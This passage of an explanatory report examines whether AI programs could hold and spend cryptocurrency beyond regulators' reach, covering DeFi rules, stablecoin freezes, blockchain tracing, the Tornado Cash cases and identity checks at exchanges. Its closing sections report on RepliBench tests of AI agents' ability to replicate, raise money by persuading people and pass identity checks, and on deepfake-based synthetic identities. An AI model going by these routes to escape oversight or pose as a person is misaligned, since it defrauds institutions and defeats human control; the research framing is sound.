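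By the same definition, an AI agent can't be a VASP either, and an agent that swaps its owner's tokens for the owner's benefit has no customer. But a developer who sells the agent's trading as a service and has power over the customers' tokens would probably qualify.

FATF sorts arrangements into three categories. Centralised arrangements have controllers whom an authority can identify, such as administrators, developers, funders or large holders of governance tokens, which carry votes on changes to the software. The standards cover these arrangements however they are marketed. In the second category, somebody has control but cannot be identified, usually because they use a pseudonym. The standards cover these arrangements in principle, but FATF advises governments to treat them as if they were unregulated when all reasonable efforts to find the controllers fail. In the third category, no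 person has control or sufficient influence, so the arrangement is truly decentralised and the standards do not cover it.

Control here means the ability to take the key decisions. The report gives supervisors a list of signs to look for on the blockchain:

- a person or group can upgrade, pause or shut down the contracts, or has undisclosed access to them
- someone can change fees, risk limits or rewards alone, or choose the source of outside prices
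- certain addresses receive the fees and profits
- someone decides who may use a pool
- a few wallets have enough governance tokens, or enough votes delegated by others, to decide the outcome

Other signs lie outside the blockchain, such as running the main website, employing the core developers, managing the treasury, setting the development plan or controlling the brand. Holding a token that has gone up in price doesn't count if the holder has no say in decisions.

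FATF deliberately keeps the list loose, with no fixed criteria or thresholds. The report is not binding, and a publicly disclosed emergency switch "may or may not" indicate control, so two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same exchange. Still, the standard for true decentralisation is demanding. Even if nobody can change an exchange's contracts, a company that runs its website and pays its developers could be enough to bring the arrangement within the rules.

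The Ooki DAO case illustrates what regulators suspect. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs a project by token vote. The founders of an American company, bZeroX, handed control of their trading software to a DAO and told users that this would keep them clear of US derivatives law. The founders kept governance tokens, which let them propose and vote on changes. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay more than 643,000 dollars. The ruling is a weak precedent because the DAO never appeared in court and the regulator won by default.

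Thefts have also revealed that some services have people who can change their rules. In April 2026 attackers took 285 million dollars in about 12 minutes from Drift Protocol, a large derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain. They tricked people who held administrative keys into approving transactions in advance, then got a worthless token accepted as collateral. A hostile buyer can also take control by collecting enough governance tokens, sometimes with money borrowed for a few seconds, to pass its own proposals.

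Today, a program can swap tokens through any contract that accepts calls from any address, whether or not someone controls the contract. If governments made controllers add identity checks, the program could use only the truly decentralised pools and trade against whatever money remained in them.

### How far regulators have got

Few of the jurisdictions that answered a Financial Action Task Force survey regulate decentralized finance (DeFi) arrangements. The survey, conducted for the task force's July 2026 update, drew answers about DeFi from 142 jurisdictions. Of these, 132 had identified no arrangement on their territory that qualifies as a virtual asset service provider. Four impose licensing or registration requirements, and two have licensed or registered an arrangement. One has taken enforcement action, and 26 have assessed the risks.

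These figures are self-reported, and "none identified" can mean that a country looked and found nothing, or that it never looked. Many could plausibly have looked and found nothing, because FATF attributes about 60 per cent of DeFi activity to North America and Europe, and less than 10 per cent to the Middle East and Africa together. But only 26 jurisdictions have assessed the risks, which suggests that most of the 132 had no firm basis for an answer. FATF (2026) went further in its press statement, describing 132 of 143 jurisdictions as not having implemented its standards for qualifying arrangements. The survey result doesn't quite support that, since a country with no qualifying arrangement has nothing to license.

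DeFi is still a small part of the crypto market, at 4 to 6 per cent by FATF's estimate. Its contracts held about 86.6 billion dollars on 10 May 2026, 85 per cent more than three years earlier. This measure, known as total value locked, understates activity on exchanges in particular, because a pool can trade its holdings many times in a day.

The money is also concentrated in a few protocols. The 12 largest hold more than 60 per cent of it and the 20 largest more than 70 per cent. If those protocols turned out to have controllers, a handful of regulators could reach most of the liquidity that a program with a large holding would need. The remaining pools would work for an agent swapping 100 dollars but would work badly for one swapping 50,000.

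### Transfers that nobody can count

Direct transfers between wallets pose a different problem for regulators, because there is no arrangement to examine and no controller to look for. Most jurisdictions that have rated the risk of these transfers call it high, but fewer than a quarter of the jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey measure their volume.

Many of the high ratings therefore rest on the absence of a responsible firm rather than on measurement. That argument is sound, and FATF adds that even a diligent exchange sees little of what happens several wallets away from its own customers. But this shows only that crime would be hard to spot, not how much of it there is.

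FATF has tried to measure how much value moves directly between users. For a review published in 2021, it obtained data from seven blockchain analysis companies. The data indicated that the amount was potentially significant and that the illicit share was possibly higher than in transactions with VASPs. But the companies' figures differed so much that FATF considered the total unclear, and it found no clear evidence of a shift towards direct transfers. In March 2026 FATF still had no definitive figures.

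A blockchain's public record shows the addresses involved in a transfer, but nothing in an address indicates whether a firm or a user holds the key. Analytics companies have to infer which addresses belong to exchanges, and any they fail to recognise look like private wallets. A person moving savings between their own wallets looks the same as a sale. Each company also classifies addresses differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Transfers between customers of the same exchange mostly never reach the blockchain, because the exchange just adjusts its own books.

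The share of direct transfers that programs make on their own is even harder to estimate, because a payment that an agent decided on leaves the same kind of blockchain entry as one that its owner typed in.

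## Freezing and tracing: what can still be stopped

Nobody has to approve a direct transfer between two self-custodied wallets, but if the wallets hold dollar stablecoins, the company that issued the tokens can usually stop the next transfer. Premise 3 is that no one can freeze a program's value or trace it to a person. Whether anyone can freeze it depends on which token the program holds, and whether anyone can trace it depends on how the money reached the program and where it goes next.

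### How an issuer freezes an address

USDC balances are entries in Circle's contract, so Circle can freeze them without having the wallet's key. The contract checks every transfer against a list of blocked addresses, or deny-list. To freeze an address, Circle signs a transaction adding it to the list, using the one key that can do so. The freeze takes effect as soon as the transaction enters a block.

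Once Circle freezes an address, its contract rejects every transfer to or from that address. A program that holds the private key can still sign transfers, but they fail and the program loses the gas. It can still spend any ether at the address. Circle doesn't need to know who holds the key, so it can freeze the funds of a program that no bank would accept as a customer. FATF notes that an issuer can see the balance of a self-custodied wallet but not the holder's identity, and can freeze the wallet once someone has linked the address to crime.

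Tether, whose USDT is the largest stablecoin, can also erase the balance of a blocked address on Ethereum and create the same number of new tokens for the victim or a government. Circle's contract has no function for erasing someone else's balance. But Circle can pause all transfers and replace the code, as CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* (2026) points out, so it could add one.

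### How much the issuers have frozen

By April 2026 Tether had frozen more than 4.4 billion dollars, over 2.1 billion of it in connection with US authorities. It says it works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. Outsiders can roughly check how much it has frozen, because each freeze is a public transaction. The compliance firm AMLBot used these transactions in *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, which puts Tether's total for those years at 7,268 addresses holding 3.29 billion dollars.

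Circle had frozen far less, about 372 addresses and $109 million from the token's launch to early 2026, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. Circle has promised to regularly publish its blocked addresses, the amounts frozen, and the dollars set aside against them. It lifts a block when an authority confirms that the legal order no longer applies or that a security incident no longer requires the block.

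*Onchain enforcement*, an analysis by the blockchain security firm Range, offers one reason for the gap. Police tend not to ask Circle for temporary freezes, because a freeze alone does nothing for the victim. Range also found that the two issuers had blocked only 32 of the 88 stablecoin addresses on the US sanctions list.

Freezes can also come too late or hit the wrong people. When thieves robbed the Drift exchange in April 2026, they moved about 230 million dollars in stolen USDC without being blocked. CryptoSlate counts 15 thefts since 2022, worth 420 million dollars, in which Circle allegedly acted too slowly. Circle had frozen 16 wallets that businesses were using a few days before the Drift theft, because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One of them was a bridge contract holding many people's tokens, an error that AMLBot thinks a manual check would have caught.

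An issuer's deny-list doesn't cover the substitute tokens that a bridge issues on another blockchain. The issuer can block the bridge's address, but this harms everyone who used the bridge.

A stablecoin issuer freezes funds only when someone gives it a reason to. A program that holds 50 USDC and draws no complaints will probably never be added to the issuer's deny-list, while one that steals 50 million may be added within an hour. A program can therefore often keep stablecoins without interference, but only until the issuer or the authorities it answers to decide to act.

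### What the GENIUS Act requires

Under the GENIUS Act, a US law signed on 18 July 2025, a company may issue payment stablecoins in the United States only if it has the technology to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn tokens or prevent their transfer, and does carry them out. An order must be final and valid, and a court or authorised agency must issue it under federal law. It must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the people affected must be able to seek a review.

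The Act also brings issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. They must identify their own customers, keep records, report suspicious activity and follow sanctions. They must have the technical means to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. American exchanges may offer foreign issuers' tokens only if those issuers can also obey lawful orders.

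The identity checks still cover only customers who deal with the issuer directly, and the Act's limits on who may offer stablecoins do not apply to direct transfers between individuals acting for themselves. A program could therefore receive USDC from another program without anyone being identified, but an American court or agency could have the tokens frozen afterwards.

Regulators must write the detailed rules, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took comments on its proposal until 1 May 2026. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest. The rules on how closely issuers must monitor tokens that have passed to later holders matter most for self-custodied wallets. FATF recommends that governments consider requiring issuers to monitor these holdings with blockchain analysis tools.

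An issuer can use an allow-list, which is stricter than a deny-list of known offenders because the contract rejects any transfer unless both addresses have been approved. FATF describes a Swiss institution that plans to use one for a Swiss franc stablecoin. Banks and crypto firms would verify the holder of each self-custodied wallet before adding its address. A program with no identified person behind it could still generate a key, but it could never receive the token. FATF finds deny-lists more common and warns that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy.

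### A stablecoin sold as immune to freezing

Freezing gives people an incentive to use tokens that nobody can freeze. FATF gives the example of a Cambodian financial group, which its references identify as Huione. Authorities found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million stolen by North Korean hackers. A stablecoin issuer then froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin, marketed as immune to freezing and beyond regulators' reach. It issued the coin on several public blockchains and on one of its own, which made tracing harder.

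According to FATF, the freeze led directly to the new coin. The evidence is the timing and the marketing, and the marketing is persuasive because the group advertised protection against freezes just after one had hit it. The frozen sum was less than 1 per cent of what the group had laundered, so even a relatively small freeze can change behaviour.

Holders of this unfreezable coin avoid the risk of a freeze but take on the risk that its issuer fails. The coin keeps its price only if people believe the issuer will pay a dollar for it, and the issuer was a group under investigation for money laundering. The US Treasury couldn't block the coin's addresses, but in October 2025 it barred American banks from keeping accounts for the group. Governments can still act against the offices, staff and bank accounts of a company that issues an unfreezable token.

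Some stablecoins have no issuing company. DAI, for example, is issued by smart contracts against deposits of other crypto assets and has no freeze function. FATF reports that sanctioned Iranian entities may move towards such coins following the mid-2025 freezes of USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

### Bitcoin, ether and the price of having no issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no deny-list. A payment is valid if the signature is valid, and nobody holds a key that can override it. The theft from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, showed how much an issuer's power to freeze coins matters. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), hackers took about 6.36 billion dollars from the exchange on 29 October 2026, most of it in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million dollars in USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million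 in USDC three minutes later. That evening Circle froze more than seven times as much as in its entire history up to early 2026.

Tether went on to freeze more. According to an early count by White in *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen*, the two companies froze about 2.37 billion of the 2.59 billion dollars in stolen USDT and USDC, or 91 per cent. Greig (2026) reported in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that all companies together had frozen 2.7 billion by 12 November. That means they had frozen at most about 330 million of the 3.8 billion stolen in other assets, less than a tenth. Novaknown, citing the analytics company TRM Labs, reports that the attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about 2.4 billion dollars.

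The thieves' haste may also have worked against them, because selling a billion dollars of stablecoins in half an hour would push their price in most pools far below the market rate, as the swap formula implies. A program with 5,000 dollars can exchange it all in one transaction without moving the price much. Freezing therefore works much better against large holdings than against small ones.

Holding ether or bitcoin protects a program from having its funds frozen by an issuer, but the dollar value of its budget then changes with the market. Bitcoin lost about 64 per cent of its dollar price in 2022, so coins worth a year of a program's dollar costs at the start of that year would have covered a little over four months at the December price. The program would need to keep a much larger reserve or buy stablecoins shortly before each payment.

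Criminals face the same choice, and most accept the risk of a freeze. The analytics company Chainalysis, whose figures FATF cites, found that stablecoins accounted for 84 per cent of the 154 billion dollars in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, but only 30 per cent of all transactions recorded on blockchains. FATF attributes the preference to stable prices, easy trading and the unlicensed brokers who turn crypto into cash and typically insist on stablecoins.

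On those figures, illicit stablecoin transactions came to about 129 billion dollars in one year, while Tether had frozen 4.4 billion in all its cases up to April 2026. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the transaction total may count the same dollar several times as it moves. Still, most people who misuse stablecoins probably never have them frozen. A stable price makes these tokens even more attractive for software that pays legitimate bills, but the issuer can freeze those tokens too.

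### How an address becomes linked to a person

Anyone can read a public blockchain, so investigators can follow a payment from address to address without a warrant. But the blockchain doesn't record names, so to link an address to a person, they need a point where the money or the person came into contact with a system that does.

Suppose an investigator wants to know who runs the program that paid 20 USDC in the earlier example. The investigator can see in the record which address first sent the program ether for gas, and that the ether came from a withdrawal at a large exchange. The exchange has the customer's name, birth date and identity document, and must produce them on a lawful request. The customer may be the developer or someone who sold ether to the developer. Either way, the investigator now has a person to question. Because the program has no name, tracing it means finding whoever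 paid for its gas, server or model.

Analytics companies do much of the tracing in advance. They label addresses that belong to exchanges, thieves and sanctioned groups, and they cluster addresses that seem to have one owner. For example, a single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, each of which needs its own signature, so analysts usually assume that one person controls them all. They are often right, but separate people can also sign a payment together.

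FATF reports a case from Singapore in which a licensed payment firm used such labels. Two wallets that the firm held had received 5.9 million and 250,000 dollars in USDT from an outside wallet. The outside wallet had earlier received 200,000 dollars from one linked to terrorist financing, and the USDT issuer had already blocked it. This indirect link justified a closer look at the firm's customers but did not prove that they knew where the money came from.

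Courts have accepted this kind of evidence alongside other records. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' bitcoin to hide its origin. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Part of the case rested on payments made in 2011 for the site's domain name. Because blockchain records are permanent, a careless payment can identify someone a decade later.

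FATF also lists the limits of tracing. Criminals can keep switching to new addresses, and moving funds between blockchains breaks up the trail. Analytics tools struggle with the more sophisticated ways of hiding money, and need trained people to interpret their results. When no regulated firm is involved, investigators have nobody to question, so they follow the money until it reaches a firm, set alerts on addresses, and combine the blockchain record with ordinary detective work. A program that earned its tokens from other programs and never sold them for dollars would be much harder to connect to anyone, though somebody would still have to be running it.

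### Money that everyone can see and nobody can return

The largest theft before the Binance attack was in February 2025, when North Korean hackers took about 1.46 billion dollars, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. According to FATF, they spread it over more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets and used mixers and bridges. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days, but FATF put the share recovered by mid-2025 at only 3.8 per cent, or about 55 million dollars.

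FATF's figure of 3.8 per cent may overstate how much was recovered. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84 per cent of the stolen money was frozen, about 69 per cent was still traceable and 28 per cent had "gone dark". If FATF's figure comes from the same count, it measures frozen money, some of which may not have been returned to Bybit.

The Binance thieves lost a larger share because they had taken so many stablecoins. By 22 November 2026 companies had frozen 2.85 billion dollars, or 45 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another 2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, where anyone could see it. Binance had not confirmed how much it had got back.

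Recovering frozen funds requires a legal process. Greig reports that the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain more than 1.2 billion dollars of the Binance money. On 23 November, the department began proceedings to take more than 1 billion dollars in stolen USDC (Casiano, 2026, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*). The government must show a court that the tokens came from the theft before anyone can return them.

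A much smaller case in Wisconsin led to a dispute over what Circle could do after a freeze. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, reported that a man who thought he was in an online relationship put part of his savings into a fake investment platform. A county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC in a private wallet, and Circle did so immediately. About four months later, a judge ordered the company to cancel those tokens and issue the same amount to a new wallet. Circle said it couldn't, and state prosecutors accused it of intentionally disobeying the court.

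As a result, neither the thief nor the victim could get at the money. The GENIUS Act might not have helped the victim, because its definition of a lawful order refers to federal law and the order came from a state court. A program that lost tokens to a thief would have the same difficulty, and would also need a person or company to bring the claim in court.

### Whether a government can sanction code

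Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, with no firm holding the money. It pools deposits from many users so that an observer can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list, which made it a crime for Americans to use it. Investigators had found that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by a North Korean group, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

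Circle blocked the sanctioned addresses from using USDC within a day. The contracts kept running for ether because nobody could switch them off. Their developers had given up the power to change the main ones in 2020.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The law allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury argued that the smart contracts were property, or that they were contracts or services, which its regulations treat as property. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own, control or keep others away from code that no one could change. It also held that an immutable smart contract is not an agreement, because there is no other party, and that it is a tool rather than a service.

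The court found that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, according to Crypto Valley Journal's summary of the ruling. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can alter, and Congress could amend the statute it interprets. It also does little for a program with a wallet, because people can own the tokens in a wallet and the Treasury can still list an address that belongs to a sanctioned person.

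In 2023 prosecutors brought criminal charges against two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

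The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which prosecuted Storm, described Tornado Cash as a service that he knowingly ran for North Korean hackers and other criminals, and that moved more than $1 billion in criminal money. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by an advocacy group that supports him, describes it as software that gives users financial privacy. The two sides disagree about whether someone transmits money if he never holds it and can't stop the contracts that move it. Storm's side says no, and the fund warned in a court filing that the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code a stranger misuses. The prosecution points to what the developers knew about the money and to what they controlled, such as the website most users went through to reach the contracts.

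Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. At the hearing in April 2026, a prosecutor appeared to suggest that people whose money had merely mixed with criminal funds might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, with Storm's motion for acquittal still pending. A third developer, Alexey Pertsev, was appealing a money-laundering conviction in the Netherlands when Willkie wrote about the case.

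Congress may settle part of the question before the courts do. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced a bill to protect developers from prosecution over code they have published. Until a law or a final judgment changes the situation, a person who releases a program that no court can stop, and who keeps running the website people use to reach it or earns money from it, risks prison for what the program does.

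## Getting money in and out through regulated firms

A newly created wallet is empty, so a program can't spend from it or pay for gas until someone sends tokens to the wallet. Premise 4 is that a program can receive funds and convert them into whatever it needs without either step going through a firm that checks identity.

### The first deposit

In the simplest case, the person who built the program funds it. Suppose a developer opens an account at a regulated exchange, deposits 100 dollars from a bank, buys 80 dollars of USDC and 20 dollars of ether, and withdraws both to the program's address. The address was created without a name, but the exchange has the developer's name on record, so an investigator can identify the developer by tracing the funding back one step.

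A developer who already owns tokens can skip the exchange, and a stranger can send tokens to any address. After a dozen transfers, the customer who first bought those tokens probably has no connection to the program. Ether and bitcoin can also enter circulation without a customer buying them first, because both networks pay new coins to the validators or miners who add blocks. But a validator has to deposit 32 ether, which costs 64,000 dollars at 2,000 dollars per ether, and a bitcoin miner has to buy specialised machines.

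So a program can receive tokens without an identity check if someone who already has them is willing to pay it. A program with nothing to sell depends on its developer for funds.

### What an exchange checks when an account is opened

A regulated exchange typically asks a new customer for the same details a bank would, plus a photograph of an identity document and a live picture of the customer's face. It compares the face with the document and checks the name against sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the exchange also identifies the people who own or control it.

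The European Union has put these duties into a single law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which requires a firm to check customers when it begins a business relationship with them. For one-off transactions, firms must generally check customers from 10,000 euros, but crypto firms must carry out the full set of checks from 1,000 euros. Below that, they must still identify the customer, so even someone who buys 50 euros of bitcoin once will have to give a name.

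A firm must also repeat its checks if it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer, or someone authorised to act for the customer. An AI agent that logs in with its owner's password could raise that doubt. Exchanges can avoid the problem by giving agents official access, as Coinbase for Agents does. Binance followed in August 2026 with a platform called Agent OS, where the agent also works inside a customer's account. According to Staunstrup (2026), in *AI-agenter får börja handla på världens största kryptobörs*, Binance's agents can trade with users' real money, and in practice users must keep the AI in check themselves.

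Under the regulation, a firm may use software to help decide whether to accept a customer, but a person must have a meaningful part in the decision. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the result. The firm must keep its records for five years, even if it rejects the applicant.

### When coins arrive from a private wallet

An exchange gives each customer an address for deposits. It can't refuse a payment to that address, but it can delay crediting the customer's balance.

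Before crediting a deposit, the exchange usually checks the sending address against the analytics companies' labels. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, EU rules require exchanges to assess and reduce the risks of transfers to or from self-hosted addresses, the EU's term for self-custodied wallets. Transparency International EU (2026) lists such transfers among the high-risk activities that call for stronger controls. An exchange may ask the customer to show that the wallet is theirs or to explain where the coins came from. The travel rule also requires names to accompany some transfers.

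FATF recommends the same approach worldwide, with extra checks for riskier wallets and monitoring for coins that leave a wallet unusually soon after arriving. This monitoring could flag a harmless trading program, because software can easily send money on within seconds of receiving it. The program's owner would then have to explain a pattern they may never have looked at.

If the exchange suspects a crime, European law forbids it to carry out the transaction until it has reported its suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit, the office that collects such reports. If the unit doesn't instruct it otherwise within three working days, the exchange may go ahead after weighing the risks. It must not tell the customer about the report, so the customer, or a program waiting for the money, would get no explanation for the delay.

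### Paying a landlord who wants a bank transfer

Suppose a program holds $5,000 in USDC in its own wallet, and its servers are in a rented room. The landlord charges $1,500 a month, payable by bank transfer, and doesn't accept tokens.

No blockchain transaction can make that payment. The program's USDC is an entry in Circle's contract, and any key can control such an entry. Dollars in a bank account are a debt that the bank owes its customer. When a tenant pays rent by transfer, the tenant's bank owes the tenant 1,500 dollars less, and the landlord's bank owes the landlord 1,500 dollars more. A debt needs a creditor, and the law recognises only people and legal entities, such as companies, as creditors. The account would therefore need a holder even without rules against money laundering. Those rules also require the bank to establish who the holder is.

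So the program needs to use somebody's account, such as its developer's account at an exchange. It sends the 5,000 USDC to that account's deposit address. The exchange screens the sending address and credits the developer, who sells the tokens for dollars and withdraws the money to a bank account, which exchanges commonly require to be in the customer's own name. The bank may ask what the 5,000 dollars are for, and if it accepts the answer, the rent payment goes out in the developer's name.

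The program could carry out nearly all these steps itself through software connections. But the 5,000 dollars belonged to the developer as soon as the exchange credited them. The developer can keep the money, may owe tax on it, and must answer the bank's questions.

A company could hold the account instead, but it would have to name the people behind the company. The program could also pay a business that takes tokens and sends dollars to the landlord, but that business would be a VASP with the same duty to identify its customer. Selling the tokens in small portions wouldn't help in the European Union, where firms must add linked transactions together and identify one-off customers whatever the amount. A friend with a bank account could pay the rent as a favour, but the transfer would be in the friend's name.

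The program has this difficulty because the landlord refuses tokens. If the landlord accepted USDC, the program could pay in seconds, and the landlord would have to find an off-ramp instead.

### The European ban on anonymous accounts

From 10 July 2027, the European Union will ban banks, other financial firms and crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts, including crypto accounts. The ban also covers any account that lets its holder hide their identity or makes transactions harder to trace, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins" such as Monero, whose blockchain conceals the payer, the payee and the amount. Owners of existing anonymous accounts must pass customer checks before anyone can use the accounts again.

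The ban applies to firms, so it doesn't stop a person in France from keeping Monero in a self-custodied wallet, or a program from receiving it in one. But licensed European exchanges won't be able to hold Monero for customers, so anyone who wants to turn it into euros will first have to swap it for something else. They will need to find someone willing to make the swap, and the exchange that receives the proceeds can ask where the funds came from.

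The date has not changed so far. In July, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) found no indication that the EU would postpone it, although AMLA, the new European anti-money-laundering authority, had missed some of its own deadlines for the detailed rules. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) gave the same date in November. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), finished on 30 September, sets out what firms must collect from customers and which electronic proofs of identity they may accept. The European Commission has to adopt the draft before it becomes binding.

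American law relies on general duties instead of a ban. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, an exchange that serves Americans is usually a money transmitter, so it must register with the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, verify its customers' identity, keep records and report suspicious activity. Under federal rules, money transmitters have more choice than banks over how they verify people, because the bank rule sets a fixed list of details to collect.

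The federal rules for money transmitters don't forbid anonymity-enhancing coins either. The bureau's 2019 guidance treats a business that transmits them as an ordinary money transmitter, which must meet its duties even if the coins hide the information it needs. New York State comes closer to the European position. Its 2015 licensing rules bar firms from knowingly allowing a transfer that conceals the identity of a customer or counterparty.

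The two approaches differ most in what a regulator has to prove. In Europe, an exchange will break the rules simply by keeping an anonymous account. Under the American federal rules, a regulator has to show that the exchange failed to check, record or report something. The result is much the same for a program with no identified person behind it, since neither system lets a firm that follows the rules open an account without an identified customer.

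### Where the checks are thin

Only some firms in the market follow the rules. In its 2026 survey, FATF asked governments how far they had got with licensing VASPs, excluding governments that ban VASPs entirely or plan to.

| Step reported to FATF in 2026 | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Require VASPs to have a licence or registration | 95 of 130 | 73% |
| Have issued at least one | 76 of 130 | 58% |
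| Have inspected VASPs (of those with a requirement) | 77 of 95 | 81% |
| Have taken enforcement or other administrative action (of those with a requirement) | 67 of 95 | 71% |

The survey answers are not entirely consistent, since more jurisdictions reported inspecting VASPs than reported licensing any, and FATF acknowledges that some claimed inspections without having a single licensed firm. Seventy-six jurisdictions reported having issued a licence, the same number as in 2025, when fewer governments answered this question. FATF's own assessors reached less favourable results than the survey, finding satisfactory licensing requirements in 59 of the 149 jurisdictions they have assessed.

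The number of countries without rules can overstate or understate how easy it is to avoid checks. FATF (2026) said in its July press statement that the jurisdictions with materially important crypto businesses account for about 97 per cent of the world market, so a country with no rules may have hardly any trade to regulate. But a firm that wants to avoid checks can incorporate in one lenient country and serve customers elsewhere over the internet.

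FATF calls such a firm an offshore VASP, one that serves clients outside the country where it is incorporated or located. Many are legitimate, but FATF reports that some seek customers in countries where they have no licence, and that some lower their identity checks and use the savings to offer better prices. Whether the customer's country can act depends on its law. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (March 2026) reports that 46 per cent of jurisdictions license firms by what they do in the country, wherever they are based. The share was lower in the July survey, where 43 of 114 jurisdictions (38 per cent) applied their requirement to at least some foreign firms.

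An offshore exchange with thin checks might open an account for a customer it barely knows, but it still has to get dollars or euros from somewhere. Some offshore firms open accounts at licensed exchanges or banks and run their own customers' business through them, which is known as nesting. Nesting can be lawful if the host knows about it. FATF is concerned about cases where the offshore firm poses as a private individual. The licensed exchange has then identified one person, while trades from many people it hasn't identified pass through the account. The volume is far too large for a private customer, but it is easy to miss because it is tiny beside the host's total business.

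Informal brokers are the third weak point. They trade crypto with customers outside exchanges, and some ask few questions. FATF mentions them in connection with sanctions evasion, North Korean thefts and terrorist financing. Many pay in cash, which helps a person far more than a program because someone has to collect it. To pay the landlord's rent, the broker would have to make a bank transfer from an account in a person's or company's name.

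Two cases that FATF describes show how much money gets through. Nigeria's financial intelligence unit traced a large investment fraud to offshore VASPs, where the money was finally cashed out, and found about 600 million dollars in one wallet linked to a global VASP. In June 2025 Spanish police broke up a network that had allegedly laundered 460 million euros from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts held under different names. So the name on an account may not be the name of whoever controls the money. A program's operator could do the same, but would need people to lend or sell their names, and each could become a witness.

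Governments have begun to respond with public warnings, the removal of apps from app stores, criminal prosecutions, and orders that cut offshore firms off from domestic banks and payment companies. These orders are probably the most effective response to a firm that must pay customers in ordinary money, because they close the licensed accounts the firm depends on.

### Whether software can pass the check itself

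A program has no legal identity, so it could pass an identity check only by pretending to be a person, which is fraud. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can do this.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* measured the skills that an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet and survive there. It tested seven leading models in a closed environment with simulated services. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at a simple simulated identity check. The researchers concluded that models would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system without human help, but expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially as image generation got better.

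Scores on the benchmark as a whole did rise. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The benchmark covers many skills besides passing identity checks, so the overall score doesn't show how much that skill improved. The models' failure in early 2025 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and the institute itself had predicted that it wouldn't last.

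In February 2026, MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* reported on narrower tests, in which the institute put 14 text-based models through 20,000 evaluations covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The models posed about as much risk as a basic internet search, though "uncensored" downloadable models were riskier than guarded commercial ones. The institute didn't test agents, which can act as well as advise, so the result has little bearing on a program trying to open an account.

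Those who defend the checks are more worried about generative AI. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) lists remote identity verification among the areas generative AI affects most, and cites a warning from Singapore's central bank that criminals can use synthetic media and forged documents when opening accounts. FATF said in July 2026 that the misuse of AI in crypto crime was growing at scale. Its examples included synthetic identities, which are invented people with plausible details, and it wants supervisors to consider whether firms can detect them.

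In the case behind FATF's warning, attackers used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to pose as recruiters, persuaded victims to install malicious software or grant access to their wallets, and stole more than a million dollars. The case shows that synthetic faces can fool people on a video call, but not how often they get past an exchange's checks. An exchange can also compare a document with official records or ask for a government-issued electronic identity. A convincing picture isn't enough to pass the electronic identity check, because the applicant must prove control of a credential.

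A program that passed the identity check would have an account in an invented name at a firm that still monitors its transactions. If the firm later doubted the documents, European law would require it to check the customer again, and the firm could hold the money in the meantime. If it did, the 5,000 dollars for the landlord would be stuck until a real person claimed it.

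## The travel rule

An exchange's identity check covers its own customer but not the other party to a transfer. The travel rule addresses this by requiring the sending firm to pass on the names of payer and payee. It also determines what a regulated firm must ask when it receives tokens from a program's wallet.

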